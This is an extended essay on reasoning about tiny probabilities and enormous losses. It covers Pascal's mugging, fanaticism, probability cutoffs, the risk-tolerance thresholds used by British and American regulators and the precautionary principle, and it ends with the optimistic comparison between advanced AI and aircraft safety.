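In an expected-harm calculation, a large enough loss can make up for any fall in its probability. If losses have no upper limit, outcomes that will almost certainly never happen can account for most of the expected harm.

### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. In this notation, 3↑3 is 3³, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still. The title refers to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God.

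Yudkowsky argued that as a threat grows larger, its probability may not fall fast enough to compensate. One formal way to assign probabilities to untested hypotheses halves the probability for each extra binary digit needed to describe them. Adding an arrow to a number in Knuth's up-arrow notation lengthens the description by only a few digits, so the threat becomes somewhat less likely while the number of victims increases enormously. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to calculate this way would let such threats override everything else.

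Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will keep any such promise. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. The expected gain is:

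(1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal hands over the wallet. If he had given a probability a million times lower, the mugger could have offered a million times more.

The same calculation applies to harms. Suppose there is a 1 in a trillion chance that a stranger will kill all 8.2 billion people unless someone pays five dollars. Paying saves 0.0082 lives in expectation, which is worth $82,000 at $10 million a life.

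One way to resist the mugger's argument is to say that the probability falls as the promise grows. Earlier in Bostrom's story, Pascal gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would repay ten times the money, but a much lower chance for 2,000 times, because the mugger probably doesn't have that much. The trick works only after Pascal gives the same probability to every magical promise, however large.

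One reader of Yudkowsky's post replied that the stranger might instead kill people only if someone pays. If that is equally likely, the two possibilities cancel. But people keep their word more often than chance would suggest, and with numbers this large, a tiny imbalance is enough to favor paying. Another reader pointed out that anyone known to pay would soon face more muggers. This is a good reason to refuse strangers, but the problem can arise without a stranger. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) replaces the magic with plausible claims about humanity's long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it.

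### Fanaticism and its alternatives

Philosophers call the principle behind these cases fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it as the view that any chance, however tiny, of a large enough benefit is better than a given sure benefit, however large. For example, a fanatic who values every life equally would give up saving a billion people for certain in exchange for a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of saving more than 10¹⁰⁹. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) also states a version for harms, that for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some more extreme disaster is worse.

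Expected harm leads to fanaticism only when the possible loss is unlimited. If only the 8.2 billion people now alive count, any risk below 1 in 8.2 billion amounts to less than one expected death. If the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's scenario count, the risk must be below 1 in 10¹⁶ for the expected loss to be less than one life.

Rejecting fanaticism causes problems even for people who never multiply probabilities by values. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten times as many years but is 0.1 percent less likely to work, and then repeats the offer.

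| Exchanges accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each exchange looks like an improvement, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of such choices must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. On a reckless theory, which is nearly the same as a fanatical one, the person should accept every exchange. On a timid theory, the person may stop at some point, after which no increase in the prize can make up for a slight fall in its probability. On a non-transitive theory, each ticket is better than the one before it, but the last is not better than the first.

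The same choice arises for harms if each step makes a disaster ten times larger and slightly less likely. Anyone who thinks every step makes things worse will end up accepting a certain disaster to avoid a much larger one that is almost impossible.

The most natural way to be timid is to put a limit on how good or bad things can get. Near that limit, further gains or losses hardly matter. Helping hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would then have almost no value if enough good things had already happened in distant galaxies. Beckstead and Thomas find this hard to accept, since nothing we do affects those galaxies. They find a limit on badness even less plausible, because an additional year of suffering does not seem less bad when many have come before it.

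The St Petersburg game is a problem for recklessness. It offers a 1 in 2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1 in 4 chance of 4, a 1 in 8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, and a ticket is therefore worth more than any prize it can give. Beckstead and Thomas also show that reckless people will usually care more about infinite rewards than about anything finite. A civilisation of such people might use nearly all its resources to look for an infinite reward that it was almost sure did not exist, even if it could have built a utopia instead.

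Giving up transitivity avoids both sets of problems but makes it difficult to choose consistently. A person who prefers the first ticket to the last could pay a small fee to return to the first, accept all 50,000 exchanges again, and then pay again. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, but they think their paradox is a fair reason to take the option more seriously.

### Wilkinson's defence

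Wilkinson argues that fanaticism is the least bad option. Most people find it absurd, but their intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as when it had a 1 in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss.

Wilkinson's most original argument concerns events that nobody can change. Suppose one option is certain to save a life, while another has a 1 in a million chance of saving an enormous number of people. Philosophers call someone who rejects fanaticism a moderate. A moderate says that the second option is no better, however many people it might save. But the value of the world as a whole also depends on the past, and nobody knows exactly how good or bad the past was.

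For any level that the world's total value might reach, saving one life makes the difference only if the total would otherwise have fallen short by one life or less. If our uncertainty about the past is spread widely enough, a shortfall that small is less than a millionth as likely as a shortfall of any size. The long shot then gives a better chance of reaching each level, so even a moderate should prefer it.

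Now suppose that all the uncertainty is about life in the ancient Indus Valley, and that years of research could remove it. The moderate has to prefer the long shot today while knowing that any possible finding would make them go back to judging it no better. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies that some arguments for fanaticism work only against certain versions of moderation, and that the rest also count against fanaticism. The St Petersburg game supports this reply. A fanatic ranks two unused tickets for the game equally, but knows in advance that after playing one they will want to swap the prize, whatever it is, for the other ticket. Wilkinson's argument therefore makes moderation harder to accept, but doesn't show that fanatics can avoid the same kind of inconsistency. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High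 Stakes*, defends a middle position, that a range of attitudes to extreme risks is rational but the most sweeping forms of both views are not.

### Treating tiny probabilities as zero

A simpler way to resist the mugger is to ignore any outcome whose probability is small enough. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714, and Monton (2019) defends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. Monton argues that we live only once, and not for very long, so we can't rely on the good long-run results that people often cite to justify maximising expected value. Even if Pascal took a 1 in 10 quadrillion gamble every second for 80 years, he would have only about a 1 in 4 million chance of ever winning.

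Wilkinson replies that the moral state of the world depends on many people's choices, so gambles that never succeed for one person may succeed for someone else. This is true when the gambles are independent. But if magic is impossible, a billion people could pay a billion muggers and every payment would be wasted, because all the gambles would fail for the same reason.

Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, gives a different reason for ignoring some probabilities. Real people have limited time and cannot calculate with perfect precision, so rules for making decisions must allow a margin of error. Everyone agrees that we may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, so with a margin of error we may also ignore those with a probability very close to zero. Wilkinson objects that the new rule needs a margin too, which would let us ignore probabilities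 twice as large, then three times as large, until we could ignore everything. Smith seems to prefer a version in which the cutoff varies with the decision, but then the problem of the mugger would return whenever the number of possible outcomes is finite.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that it is sometimes reasonable to round a very small probability to zero, because our evidence usually can't support an exact figure. This may be the most practical argument for doing so. Pascal had no evidence that could distinguish 1 in 10 quadrillion from a probability a thousand times larger or smaller. But the same uncertainty is a reason for caution about very low estimates of danger, because if the argument behind a one-in-a-billion estimate is flawed, the real risk could be much higher.

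### Where to put the cutoff

Nobody has found a natural place for the cutoff. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* looks for a principled cutoff but admits that some arbitrariness remains.

A fixed probability cutoff can also exclude every possible outcome. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars, from −1 to some very large number. If the largest prize is $10 million, each result has a probability of about 1 in 10 million. Someone who ignores everything less likely than 1 in a million would ignore all of these results, even though the game pays about $5 million on average and the player can lose at most a dollar.

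Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the two extreme ends, except to break ties. This solves Pruss's problem, because most of the prizes lie between the extremes. But the repaired rule can give far too much weight to a small difference in probability. With a cutoff of one in a million, preventing a 1.01 in a million chance of one death would take priority over preventing a 0.99 in a million chance of everyone dying.

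A further difficulty is that people can slice a risk until each slice falls below the cutoff. Suppose that an airline flight has a 1 in 10 million chance of a fatal crash, which is close to ICAO's rate for 2025. With a cutoff of one in a million, every passenger and pilot may treat that chance as zero. But airlines make about 40 million flights a year:

40,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 4 crashes a year

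The chance of a year without a crash is only about 2 percent. If each crash kills 150 people, a device that halved the risk would save 300 lives a year. At $10 million a life, that is worth $3 billion, or $75 for each of the year's 40 million flights. An airline that applied the cutoff to each flight would refuse to pay even a cent for the device on any of them.

Dividing a risk into short periods has the same effect. A 1 in 10,000 annual risk of human extinction is about 1 in 88 million per hour but about 1 percent per century. Applying the cutoff to the total risk would help, but someone must then decide whether the total covers a flight, an airline, a year or a century. Almost any danger that continues for long enough will exceed the cutoff.

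### What safety engineers do about one in a million

In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, argues that people already take small probabilities of disaster seriously and are right to do so. By Lewis's rough figures, a jet engine fails once in 400,000 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies a two-engined jet for 20,000 hours has at most about a 1 in 10 chance of ever having an engine fail. Pilots still practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before every take-off, and nobody considers this a case of Pascal's mugging. Yet fewer than 1 flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because of an engine failure, and any one briefing or training session removes only a small part of that risk.

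Lewis says much the same about astronomers who search for asteroids and engineers who inspect buildings, which may collapse about once in a million building-years. A voter in an election with 10 million voters has at best about a 1 in a million chance of casting the deciding vote, but many people think it reasonable to vote for the good of everyone else. Lewis argues that if any of these precautions is a waste of money, we can show it by multiplying probabilities by losses, without a special rule against small probabilities.

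Lewis therefore suggests that nobody should dismiss a risk of one in a million or more as Pascalian. At some point below that, a different approach may be needed, and Lewis thinks 1 in 10 billion might reasonably count as Pascalian. Lewis also recognises that a risk's probability depends on how it is sliced. By one rough estimate, crossing a British road without looking carries about an 8 in a million chance of serious injury. Someone who did this once a day for 80 years would have about a 1 in 5 chance of being seriously injured. Lewis concludes that the one-in-a-million threshold may be too cautious, and that a risk deserves attention if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of slicing it.

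The main reply is that these precautions concern risks that add up. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* makes this point about seatbelts and helmets, examples used by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. Wearing a seatbelt on one trip prevents very little, but wearing one on every trip reduces a substantial overall risk. This reason for wearing seatbelts does not imply that people should make arbitrarily large sacrifices for a single one-in-a-million chance of an enormous reward.

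Accident rates in aviation and road safety are well founded because they come from counting many events. Engineers can count engine failures and check whether training reduces the number that end in crashes. If they spend money on safety across 40 million flights, they can expect fewer crashes. Pascal's probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion was a guess about a single event, and there were no similar events to count before or after it.

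This reply explains most of Lewis's examples, but asteroids are harder to fit. Lewis puts the chance of a "planet killer" at between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million per century, which is tiny even when added up over a lifetime. But the estimate rests on good evidence about how often such objects hit the Earth, and multiplying the probability by the number of deaths gives a moderate answer. If an impact would kill all 8.2 billion people, the expected harm is between 8 and 82 deaths a year. Removing the risk entirely would be worth $82 million to $820 million a year, so a government can take it seriously without being fanatical.

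### Three questions about a small number

A reader given a tiny probability of an enormous loss can first check whether it is the total probability or only the probability per unit, such as per flight, per hour or per person. If it is per unit, the next step is to multiply it by the number of units exposed to the danger.

It matters whether evidence supports the estimated probability. A count of past events is the best evidence, but a tested physical theory or a record of smaller events can also help. If the probability is only a guess, its exact size means little, and multiplying it by billions of lives does not make it more reliable.

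The last question is whether action can change the probability, and if so, in which direction and by roughly how much. Even when a danger is large, one person may have only a minute chance of making a difference. For example, many estimates of the risk from advanced AI are several percent, but one donor's effect on that risk might be tiny and hard to estimate.

| Danger | Tiny in total, or only per unit? | What supports the number? | Can action change it? |
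|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal airline crash | Only per flight | Counted accidents | Yes, and the accident rate can confirm it |
| Planet-killing asteroid | In total | Past impacts and telescope surveys | Probably: space agencies have begun testing ways to avoid a collision |
| The mugger's threat | In total | A stranger's word | Unknown: paying could even make things worse |

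## Does "safe" mean a known and accepted risk?

Once someone has estimated a risk, people still have to decide whether it is low enough. They usually do this by asking whether the thing is safe, and one common argument treats the answer as a choice of number:

1. Nothing people do is free of risk.
2. People still call some things safe, such as lifts, bridges and airliners, and they are right to.
3. These things are safe because people know the risk and judge it acceptable.
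4. Safety, for any technology, is therefore a matter of choosing a level of risk to accept.

The third step comes from William Lowrance's *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), which defined a thing as safe if people judge its risks acceptable. Lowrance argued that scientists can measure a risk but have no special authority to call it acceptable, so that judgement belongs to the public or its representatives. The argument is a good answer to anyone who demands zero risk, since that demand would rule out every technology, including those that replace something more dangerous.

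The first premise is hard to dispute. Healy (1978), in *What is hazardous?*, lists it among the principles behind any judgement of acceptable risk. Healy also lists the principle that people need some benefit to compensate them for taking a risk, which points to a gap in the argument. Suppose a patient who will otherwise die within weeks accepts an operation, knowing that it kills 4 patients in 10. Nobody would call the operation safe. If a drug for the disease then appears, the operation becomes unacceptable, although it is as dangerous as before. The acceptability of a risk depends on the benefits and the alternatives much more than safety does.

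Under Lowrance's definition, a faulty toaster is also safe if its owner doesn't know about the fault. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, who wrote a standard textbook on engineering ethics, fixed this by requiring that reasonable people would accept the risk if they fully knew it.

### How regulators chose their numbers

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer the level of risk people accept from what they were already doing. He assumed that society had found a rough balance between risks and benefits by trial and error, and that accident statistics would reveal it. He measured risk in deaths per person per hour of exposure. For similar benefits, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them, such as the supply of electricity. The highest voluntary risks were close to the death rate from disease,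 about one in a million per hour, or nearly 1 percent a year. A thousandth of that is about 1 in 114,000 a year.

But people may live with a risk because they don't know about it or have no alternative. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to rate 30 activities and technologies. The members generally thought the current risks were too high. The statistics Starr used had measured the risks people tolerated, which were higher than the risks they found acceptable.

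Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) made this distinction official in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), which followed a public inquiry into a new reactor at Sizewell. In HSE's terms, people accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. They tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it, and expect further reductions where possible. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the scheme from nuclear power to other industries.

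| Band | Worker's risk of death per year | Risk of death per year for a member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, except for special reasons | above 1 in 1,000 | above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable, if as low as reasonably practicable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million |
| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in a million | below 1 in a million |

HSE chose 1 in 1,000 because it was about the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily faced. Only fishermen and a few small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced more. For the public it divided this by ten, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million was roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home. HSE adopted a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear power stations. These limits rarely make a difference, because most industries do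 much better. In 1999–2000, for example, the death rate in British construction was 1 in 21,438.

The duty to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable" matters more. It goes back to a court case about whether a mine's owners should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. As HSE explains, the court held that an owner must weigh the risk against the measures needed to eliminate it. The owner can refuse a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

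Suppose 200 people live near a plant that gives each of them a 1 in 20,000 risk of death a year, and a new valve would halve that risk for 20 years:

200 × 1/40,000 × 20 = 0.1 lives saved

At £2 million a life, this benefit is worth £200,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a valve costing £400,000. Under the British duty, the company would have to fit it even though the risk was already well inside the tolerable band, unless a cost of twice the benefit counted as grossly disproportionate.

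The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its safety goals in 1986 by comparing the risks from reactors with the other risks people nearby face. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of accidental death for people living within a mile of a plant, and the plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of fatal cancer for people within ten miles. About 1 in 2,000 people die in accidents each year and about 1 in 500 die of cancer, so the limits are about 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year.

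The NRC also uses a working limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage. If 400 reactors were exactly at this limit, one core would be damaged every 25 years on average. NRC (2000) records a debate over whether to make preventing core damage a fundamental goal, as the agency's advisers had recommended two years earlier. The two goals for neighbours count only deaths, so they miss much of the harm at Fukushima, where radiation killed few people, if any, but more than 100,000 had to leave their homes.

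American radiation rules have long combined a maximum dose with a duty to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". The NRC now wants to drop the duty and keep the dose limit (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). Plants would instead have to take stricter measures as doses approached the limit. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the change was "just removing the ambiguity" and expected no major changes at existing large reactors. The NRC was still preparing the change in late August (Brumfiel, 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*).

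In 1992 Britain's HSE estimated that a worker who received 1 millisievert of radiation a year had a 1 in 20,000 annual risk of dying from it, and that 5 millisieverts carried a risk of 1 in 4,000. The American limit for workers is 50 millisieverts. At the same rate, receiving that dose every year would carry a risk of 1 in 400, more than twice what HSE considers just tolerable. The NRC says its limits are well below the doses associated with health effects. In Britain the second rule, the duty to go lower, matters most in practice. That duty would be redundant if safety only meant staying under an accepted level.

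The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once looked for a single acceptable level of risk and found that none would suit every case. *Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, 1994) quotes the EPA's list of other factors that matter, including how certain the risk is, whether people chose it, whether anyone compensates them, and whether the damage is reversible. Each of these factors raises a problem for one of the argument's terms, "known", "accepted" or "level".

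### How well a risk has to be known

Many risk analysts use "risk" to mean expected harm, a usage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. In *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (2006), the philosophers Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson argued that safety depends on epistemic uncertainty as well as expected harm. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge, including doubt about whether a stated probability is right. On their account, two systems with the same estimated risk can therefore differ in safety.

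Two valves might each have an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of failing per use. The first has failed 100 times in a million uses. The second is new. Its engineers are 99 percent sure it will practically never fail, but there is a 1 percent chance of a design flaw that would make it fail once in 100 uses. Averaged over both possibilities, its chance of failing is also 1 in 10,000. Möller, Hansson and Peterson would call the first valve safer because we know much more about it.

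Someone who cares only about expected harm can reply that the valves are equally safe, because each has one expected failure over 10,000 uses. The first valve has a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in those uses. The second has only about a 1 percent chance, but it will fail about 100 times if it has the flaw. Some buyers would even prefer the second. The uncertainty clearly does change what the owner should do. Testing the new valve a few hundred times would almost certainly reveal the flaw if it has one, while further tests of the old valve would reveal very little.

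The way engineers work is better evidence for their view. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, imagines a shipbuilder who designs an unsinkable ship. The calculated chance of sinking is so small that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation could be wrong. The *Titanic*'s builders divided its hull into 16 watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger, and provided lifeboats for only about half the people on board.

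Justifying the lifeboats may not require a new concept of safety, though. Suppose the ship will sail for 30 years, lifeboats would save 1,500 people if it sank, and the calculated chance of sinking is 1 in 10 million a year. The lifeboats would then save 0.0045 expected lives, so at $4.5 million they cost $1 billion per life. Now add a 1 percent chance that the calculation is badly wrong and the true risk is 1 in 1,000 a year. This adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk, a hundred times the original figure, and the cost falls to about $10 million per life. At the value of a life usually used in the United States, the lifeboats are now roughly worth buying. Ord and colleagues applied the same correction to safety arguments for particle colliders.

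Hansson doubts that a calculation can accurately account for its own errors. In the example, the 1 percent and the 1 in 1,000 were guesses. Engineers often deal with such doubts without probabilities, for instance by building a bridge to hold twice its greatest expected load. A safety factor like this covers unexpectedly heavy loads and weak materials, which engineers can partly describe with statistics. It also covers mistaken theory, unknown ways of failing and human error, for which they usually have no good figures.

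Both sides would fit the lifeboats, so their dispute over the definition matters less than their agreement that a low estimate of risk is not enough if little evidence supports it. Britain's HSE likewise does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is none. It says it would not license a reactor of the Chernobyl type, because the nuclear reaction can speed up when the cooling water turns to steam. This objection is to the design and does not depend on an estimated accident rate.

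### Who accepts the risk

HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people. It regards the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the oil and chemical works at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable after Parliament had discussed the danger and the companies had made improvements. That was a legitimate public decision, but it did not mean that the people living beside the works had consented to the risk. HSE notes that a tolerable risk need not be acceptable to everyone. Passengers on the 737 MAX had even less say, since they boarded without knowing the official estimate of its risk.

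The people who bear a risk are often different from those who benefit. HSE gives the example of a dam, which endangers people living nearby but benefits others further away. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis adds up everyone's gains and losses, so a project passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do.

Fischhoff proposed a stricter test, under which a technology is acceptable to society only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member. Suppose a factory gives a million people £100 a year each but exposes the 100 of them who live nearby to an annual 1 in 1,000 risk of death. Its benefits total £100 million a year, and it causes 0.1 expected deaths a year, which cost £200,000 at £2 million a life, so it easily passes the ordinary test. But each of the 100 neighbours receives £100 for bearing a risk valued at £2,000, so the factory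 fails Fischhoff's test. To pass, it would have to pay each neighbour at least another £1,900 a year, or £190,000 in total, less than 0.2 percent of the benefits.

A fixed limit on individual risk does not solve this problem, because it leaves out the benefits. Fischhoff compares two people who live at the edge of a plant and are subject to the same limit of one in a million. One is a middle-aged worker who moved there for cheap housing and a short commute. The other is a child whose parents could not afford to leave when the plant was built.

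One objection to requiring everyone's consent is that it would forbid almost everything. Each driver puts every nearby pedestrian at some risk, so a single pedestrian could veto driving. Fischhoff accepts that nobody can ask everyone about everything, especially since some pollutants spread through the atmosphere and could reach everyone on Earth. Fischhoff instead proposes using careful interviews to find out what trade-offs most people would accept, and judging technologies by those. This is workable, but finding out what most people would accept is not the same as getting each person's consent.

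In other work, Hansson offers a different answer, that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Most people gain from roads on which everyone imposes similar small risks on everyone else, so driving can be acceptable without each pedestrian's consent. But a village that bears all the danger of a plant supplying a distant city may have a fair complaint. This standard is too broad to settle close cases, because people will disagree about what is fair, but it rules out the clearest abuses without giving everyone a veto.

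Some risks fall outside any such system. Almost none of the people whom the first atomic bomb test might have killed knew that Compton or anyone else was deciding how much risk to accept. HSE observes that people may tolerate different risks in war than in peace. That might excuse the decision, but the people at risk still had not consented to it.

### Losses that happen only once

A level of risk is usually a rate, such as a number of deaths per year. Tolerating a rate makes sense when losses recur and a society can absorb them. Airlines that lose a few aircraft a year can insure them, compensate the victims' families and learn from the crashes. If a loss destroys the whole society, there are no later years over which to spread it, and nobody is left to pay compensation or learn from it.

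HSE's bands give strange results for such a loss. Suppose an activity has a 1 in a million chance each year of killing everyone. Each person's risk is then at the upper limit of the broadly acceptable band, although the expected harm is 8,200 deaths a year. At 1 in 10,000 a year, or about 1 percent a century, each person's risk would still be just within the tolerable band.

The limit for large accidents is much stricter. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths becomes 1 in 50,000 for 500 deaths and about 1 in 800 billion for 8.2 billion deaths. HSE never intended the limit to be extended that far, since it applies only to major industrial sites. HSE also says that society regards some risks as unacceptable because the consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood".

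A tolerated death rate can be misleading even when the possible losses are far short of extinction. Starr counted about four deaths a year for each large conventional power station and used that figure as a benchmark for nuclear power. If each nuclear plant had an accident that killed 4,000 people once in 1,000 years, the expected harm would be the same. But 400 such plants would have an accident every two and a half years on average, and the public would be very unlikely to regard that as a level of risk it had already accepted.

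Every death is irreversible, however, and so are many dams and motorways. If irreversibility were enough to forbid a project, we could build very little. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued more narrowly that permanent changes call for caution because they remove the chance to act on what we learn later.

Suppose a dam has a 60 percent chance of bringing a net benefit of £10 million and a 40 percent chance of doing £12 million of net harm. Waiting a year would cost £1 million but would reveal which it will be. The expected values are:

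- Build a permanent dam now: (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 12) = £1.2 million
- Wait, and build only if the news is good: (0.6 × 10) − 1 = £5 million
- Build now, if removing a bad dam would limit the loss to £2 million: (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 2) = £5.2 million

Building now is better than waiting unless the dam is permanent. Irreversibility therefore adds a cost but doesn't rule out the project. Waiting helps only if people learn something during the year. Otherwise, the delay would waste £1 million.

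### Precaution and its critics

Delay can also cause deaths. Each person in Britain has roughly a one in a million chance of being killed by electricity each year, but HSE points out that electricity saves many more lives by powering heating, lighting and life-support machines. *Risk within Reason* argues that society often gives too much weight to vivid but improbable dangers, to new technologies whose risks are hard to estimate, and to harm caused by acting rather than by failing to act. If a vaccine would save 10,000 lives a year, two more years of testing would lead to 20,000 deaths. If the tests had a 1 percent chance of preventing a disaster that would kill 100,000 people, they would save only 1,000 lives in expectation.

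The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky went further in *Searching for Safety* (1988), arguing that societies become safer mainly by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them. This process also makes them richer, which gives them more resources to cope with the next danger. A rule that forbids any trial until someone proves it harmless would stop people from discovering what is safe. The history of airliners, including the lessons of the Comet crashes, supports this argument.

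Trial and error works best when each error is small enough to survive and clear enough to understand. Wildavsky's approach therefore favours many small, varied trials. But some dangers cannot be tested on a small scale. A laboratory can practise its safety procedures on a harmless virus, but this would not show how well the world would contain a pandemic.

Cass Sunstein, who argued for dealing with unlikely catastrophes first, is also the best-known critic of strong forms of the precautionary principle. These forbid any action that might cause serious harm until someone shows that it is safe. Sunstein objects that every option carries risks. For example, building a nuclear plant might cause serious harm, but so might burning more coal instead, and the principle forbids both if applied consistently.

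Sunstein prefers cost-benefit analysis, partly because it corrects for biases in how people think about risk. Erman and Möller call this one of Sunstein's most important arguments, and note that the philosopher Andreas Christiansen has found it inadequate. Correcting a bias also requires some idea of the true risk, which is easier to get for car crashes than for events without a record. Sunstein allows a separate principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as the precautions are not too costly.

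Official versions of the precautionary principle are weaker than the one Sunstein attacks. A United Nations conference agreed in 1992 that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. HSE applies the principle only if there is good reason to believe serious harm might occur, and if the uncertainty is too great for an ordinary risk assessment. The reason can be evidence or a plausible account of how the harm would happen. HSE then constructs credible scenarios, sometimes including the worst possible case, and plans for them.

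Planning for the worst case is often a bad rule. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker who has to choose between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Someone who always avoids the worst outcome would have to take the dull job, however safe the flight.

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner drew on conditions from John Rawls to set out when such reasoning is defensible. The people deciding must lack reliable probabilities. They must care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. The other options must have outcomes they cannot accept, and the threat must be realistic. The flight to Chicago fails the first condition because airliners have a known accident rate. It fails the second too, because the better job matters a great deal to the New Yorker.

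Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) answers Sunstein more directly. Steel requires consistency, meaning that the principle must not forbid the same precaution it recommends. Among the precautions that pass this test, people should choose the one with the lowest cost. If a plausible chance of catastrophe is enough to forbid nuclear power, and replacing it with coal carries an equally plausible chance of catastrophe, then a ban on nuclear power fails the test. Requiring stricter reactor designs might pass.

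The Brookhaven collider is a more favourable case for precaution. Postponing it for a year or two to check the safety argument risked no catastrophe, so a precautionary rule could recommend the delay without contradicting itself. The remaining question was whether dangerous strangelets were a realistic enough threat to justify the delay. An untested vaccine during a deadly pandemic is a much harder case. Using it and withholding it could both lead to a very large number of deaths, so trying to avoid the worst case gives no clear answer, and people have to compare the probabilities, however rough.

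## Comparing advanced AI with aircraft

Optimists and pessimists about advanced AI both often compare it with aircraft. Optimists point out that airliners used to be dangerous, and that engineers made them extremely safe by improving them a little at a time. They assume that AI developers can learn from failures as aircraft manufacturers did. Pessimists ask who would board an airliner if its engineers gave it a 10 percent chance of crashing, which assumes that a 10 percent estimate means as much for AI as it would for a plane.

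### Turbojets in 1920

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, is the best-known defender of the optimistic version of this comparison. In a post quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he compared worrying about superhuman AI today to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920, nearly two decades before the first jet aircraft flew. He said AI would become safe the way cars and aeroplanes did, through "a process of iterative refinement".

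LeCun explained the argument in a 2023 interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*. He said it would have been stupid in 1960 to build the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people on board without testing it and hope it didn't blow up. He does not expect anyone to build superintelligent AI that way either. Anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, but designing one that doesn't takes expertise. He proposes building fixed objectives into an AI system so that it cannot break its guardrails while it carries out a task. Choosing the guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws for people.

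This argument is partly about timing. LeCun said in 2023 that nobody could make superintelligent AI safe yet because nobody had a good design for it. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he has no doubt that machines will one day match humans in every domain, but still thinks this will take "a few conceptual breakthroughs" and not just larger versions of today's models.

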